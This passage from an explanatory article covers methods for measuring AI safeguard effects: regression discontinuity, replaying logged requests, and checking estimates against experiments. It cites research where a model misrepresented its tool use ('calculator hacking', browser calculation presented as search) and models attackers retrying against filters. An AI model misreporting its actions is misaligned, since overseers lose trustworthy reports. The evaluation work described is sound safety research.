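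In a hypothetical example, 12-month survival falls by half a percentage point for each point of risk, and the strict filter, used above a cut-off of 60, adds 15 percentage points. If risk scores are evenly spread, average survival is 75% below the cut-off and 65% above it, so the strict filter looks harmful. Among deployments within ten points of the cut-off, the averages are 62.5% and 72.5%. This 10-point gain still understates the filter's effect because the strictly filtered group is riskier. The analyst therefore fits a line on each side and extends both to the cut-off, where they give 60% and 75%, a difference of 15 points.

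Schuessler and colleagues developed their censoring correction for this design. The analyst replaces each deployment's 12-month survival with the transformed outcome described earlier, which is built from cross-fitted machine-learning models of survival and censoring. The analyst then fits the two lines to these transformed outcomes, and the gap between the lines at the cut-off is the estimated effect of the strict filter.

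Besides the usual assumption about censoring, the method requires every kind of deployment to have some chance of remaining under observation for the full 12 months. If staff sometimes override the rule, the analyst also divides the rise in survival at the cut-off by the rise in the share of deployments with a strict filter. For example, if that share rises only from 20% to 70%, survival rises by 7.5 points, and dividing by 0.5 gives 15 points again. This estimate applies to the deployments whose filter is determined by the rule.

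Schuessler and colleagues applied a regression discontinuity to data on 17,351 men in an American cancer-screening trial. Men with more than 4 nanograms of prostate-specific antigen per millilitre of blood qualified for a prostate biopsy, and exceeding that threshold raised the chance of having one by 18 percentage points. Having a biopsy raised the probability of a cancer diagnosis within ten months by an estimated 42 points (95% interval 4 to 79), because biopsies found cancers that were already there. Similarly, a strict filter that uncovers more incidents would appear to make them happen sooner, so a regression discontinuity removes confounding but not detection bias.

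A biopsy was estimated to reduce life expectancy over 15 years by four months, with an interval from a loss of 66 months to a gain of 55. Intervals this wide are common because only data near the cut-off are informative. In the simulations with 5,000 observations, one standard program produced 95% intervals for survival that averaged 26 to 33 percentage points wide. A program that assumes the score has a gradual effect on survival roughly halved the width.

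The estimate applies only to deployments near the cut-off. The 15 points in the example do not show how a strict filter would affect a bot that scores 20 or 95. A company with several cut-offs gets several estimates, but each is for a different level of risk, so joining them into one dose-response curve would mix the effect of intensity with differences between deployments. The design also fails if teams adjust their answers to score 59. An unusually large number of deployments just below the cut-off is a warning sign of this.

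Horta Ribeiro and colleagues used a regression discontinuity to study a safeguard in production, with data on 412 million Facebook comments from the summer of 2022. Facebook scores comments for threats and incitement, hides those above one threshold and deletes those above a higher one. Users whose comments scored just below the deletion threshold had an average of 0.23 further comments hidden or deleted in the following week. For first-time offenders, deletion lowered the number of further comments hidden or deleted by 0.12. These users also posted less at first, but that effect faded within a month, while the drop in rule-breaking lasted. Hiding comments had no detectable effect.

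This cut-off applies to individual messages, so the study shows the effect of deleting one borderline comment, not the effect of moving Facebook's threshold. Deleted comments would otherwise have been hidden, so the study compares two safeguards rather than a safeguard with none. But the result is clear evidence that people change their behaviour after a safeguard acts on them.

### Replaying recorded requests

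An operator can also rerun logged requests under a different filter. This compares each request with itself, which removes confounding by context. The operator can even try weaker settings, since no user sees the answers.

OpenAI has tested this approach on a large scale, changing the model instead of the filter. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues sampled conversations with an existing model, deleted its last answer and had a new model write another. They then used an automated grader to check for 20 kinds of bad behaviour, such as hateful content or lying about the use of tools. After release, they ran the same grader on the new model's real conversations. The study used about 1.3 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026.

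OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. For a true rate of 10 in 100,000, that means a forecast of 15 or about 7. When the rate of a kind of disallowed content changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecasts got the direction right in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, which uses prompts that caused trouble before, got it right in seven.

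For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues compared the simulation with a much simpler forecast, which assumed that every rate would stay the same as for the previous model. The simulation did better in 11 of 20 categories, but its average score was no better. Its worst forecast was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses a web browser as a calculator and presents this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high.

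The researchers traced most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real environments. They found this by having GPT-5.4 answer its own recent conversations again, which should have reproduced the known rates but sometimes didn't. An operator who wants to replay logs with a stricter filter should first replay them with the current filter and check whether this reproduces the known rates.

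Outsiders can do something similar with public data. Sheahan and Carroll (2026), in *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, replayed about 100,000 WildChat conversations that volunteers shared in 2023 and 2024. In the main paper's comparison, forecasts from these conversations were wrong by a factor of 2.44 on average, against 1.75 for forecasts from recent private data. Their errors were about 37 times as large for failures connected with tools and long tasks as for other categories, so an operator of AI agents should not rely on old chats.

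Another limit is that, according to OpenAI, the method can't be expected to measure behaviour that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. The help-desk bot in the earlier example had its first incident after exactly 200,000 requests, and worse harms could be much rarer.

Replay also doesn't account for how users react to a filter. Suppose an attacker tries up to three times, and each attempt succeeds with a probability of 50% under a loose filter and 20% under a strict one. Replaying the logged attempts under the strict filter gives 60% fewer successes. But attackers who fail under the strict filter would try again, so the share who eventually succeed would fall from 87.5% to 48.8%, a drop of only 44%. Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement when they simulated several turns of a conversation, but they were replacing a model in ordinary traffic, which is an easier case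 than a filter that faces determined attackers.

Replay can also cause harm. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at Meta that replays recorded requests to test new code for recommendations. The code under test can call services that also serve real users, and some replayed requests crashed those services. Similarly, replaying an AI agent's request could send a real payment. Williams and colleagues avoided this by having another model imitate the tools. When the imitating model had access to the original conversation, the matching version of the code and similar records, a model trying to pick out the real run did no better than chance.

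### A controlled test and a before-and-after comparison

Two smaller studies show what happens when an operator has control over context or realistic conditions, but not both.

*AIR* (Xiao, Sun and Chen, 2026) tested a system that writes a new safety rule after each incident. One agent did household tasks in a simulated home, where an incident might be pouring coffee over a television. The agent attempted the same 100 tasks in three rounds. It caused 67 incidents in the first round, when it had no rules, 5 in the second, and 2 in the third, by which time it had 11 rules.

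Differences in task risk can't explain this fall, because the tasks stayed the same. But the system wrote its rules in response to incidents on these tasks, so the later rounds mostly measure how well it prevents repeats. Since 11 rules prevented 65 incidents, each rule must cover several tasks on average, which is some evidence that the rules would work on new ones. Testing them on 100 new tasks would have given stronger evidence.

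Nadgowda and colleagues compared Meta's production replay system before and after the company added three protections. These redirected some replayed traffic to separate machines, stopped experiments when a shared service became unhealthy, and limited how many machines a faulty request could reach. The same number of experiments ran in each period, and the recorded burden of certain failures on Meta's computing resources fell to zero over the 81 days of follow-up.

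They call this an observed outcome and "not a causal estimate" of the protections' effect on the rate of faults. They are right, because faults kept occurring and other things may have changed at the same time. The protections quite plausibly contained the damage, since the paper explains how each one does so. But no group of similar experiments ran without them during the follow-up, so the size of their effect is unknown.

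### Checking a log estimate with a small experiment

An experiment can also test whether the adjustments in a log analysis worked. The analyst uses the log to predict the experiment's result, then runs the experiment and compares the result with the prediction. No published study appears to have done this for an AI safeguard.

In the running example, the coin flip adds 0.5 to some filters. An analyst who can't see the risk groups would predict from the log that this increase raises 12-month survival by 0.4 percentage points. The experiment with 640 deployments would find a gain of around 9.5 points, with a margin of about 6.6 either way, and would detect the analyst's error about three times in four. If a better adjustment predicted a gain of 6 points, the same experiment would miss the remaining error about four times in five. A small experiment can therefore detect a large error in an estimate,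 but failing to detect one doesn't show that the estimate is accurate.

For the two figures to be comparable, the prediction should be for the same change in intensity, the same kinds of deployments and the same length of follow-up as the other figure, and the operator should look for incidents in the same way for both.

The analyst should also fix the prediction before seeing any results. Williams and colleagues publicly registered their forecasts and scoring rules. They revised the forecasts after GPT-5.4's release, but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes. They later found mistakes in two of the baselines. They reported that, after correction, their simulation beat the test with troublesome prompts in six of nine categories, down from eight. Without a public record, readers could not tell such a correction from a convenient change of method.

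If the prediction matches the experimental result, the analyst has a reason to trust the log estimate for similar deployments and similar changes. An experiment that only strengthened filters provides much less evidence about the effect of weaker ones.

If the estimate from the logs disagrees with the experiment, it is better to ask staff what they knew that the log doesn't record, add it to the context and estimate again than to shift the whole curve by the size of the gap. In the running example, observed survival is 24 points too high at intensity 0.5 and 14 points too low at 1.5, so no single shift would correct both. The new estimate then needs to be checked against a new experiment, because an analyst who keeps trying adjustments until one matches the old result will eventually find one by luck.
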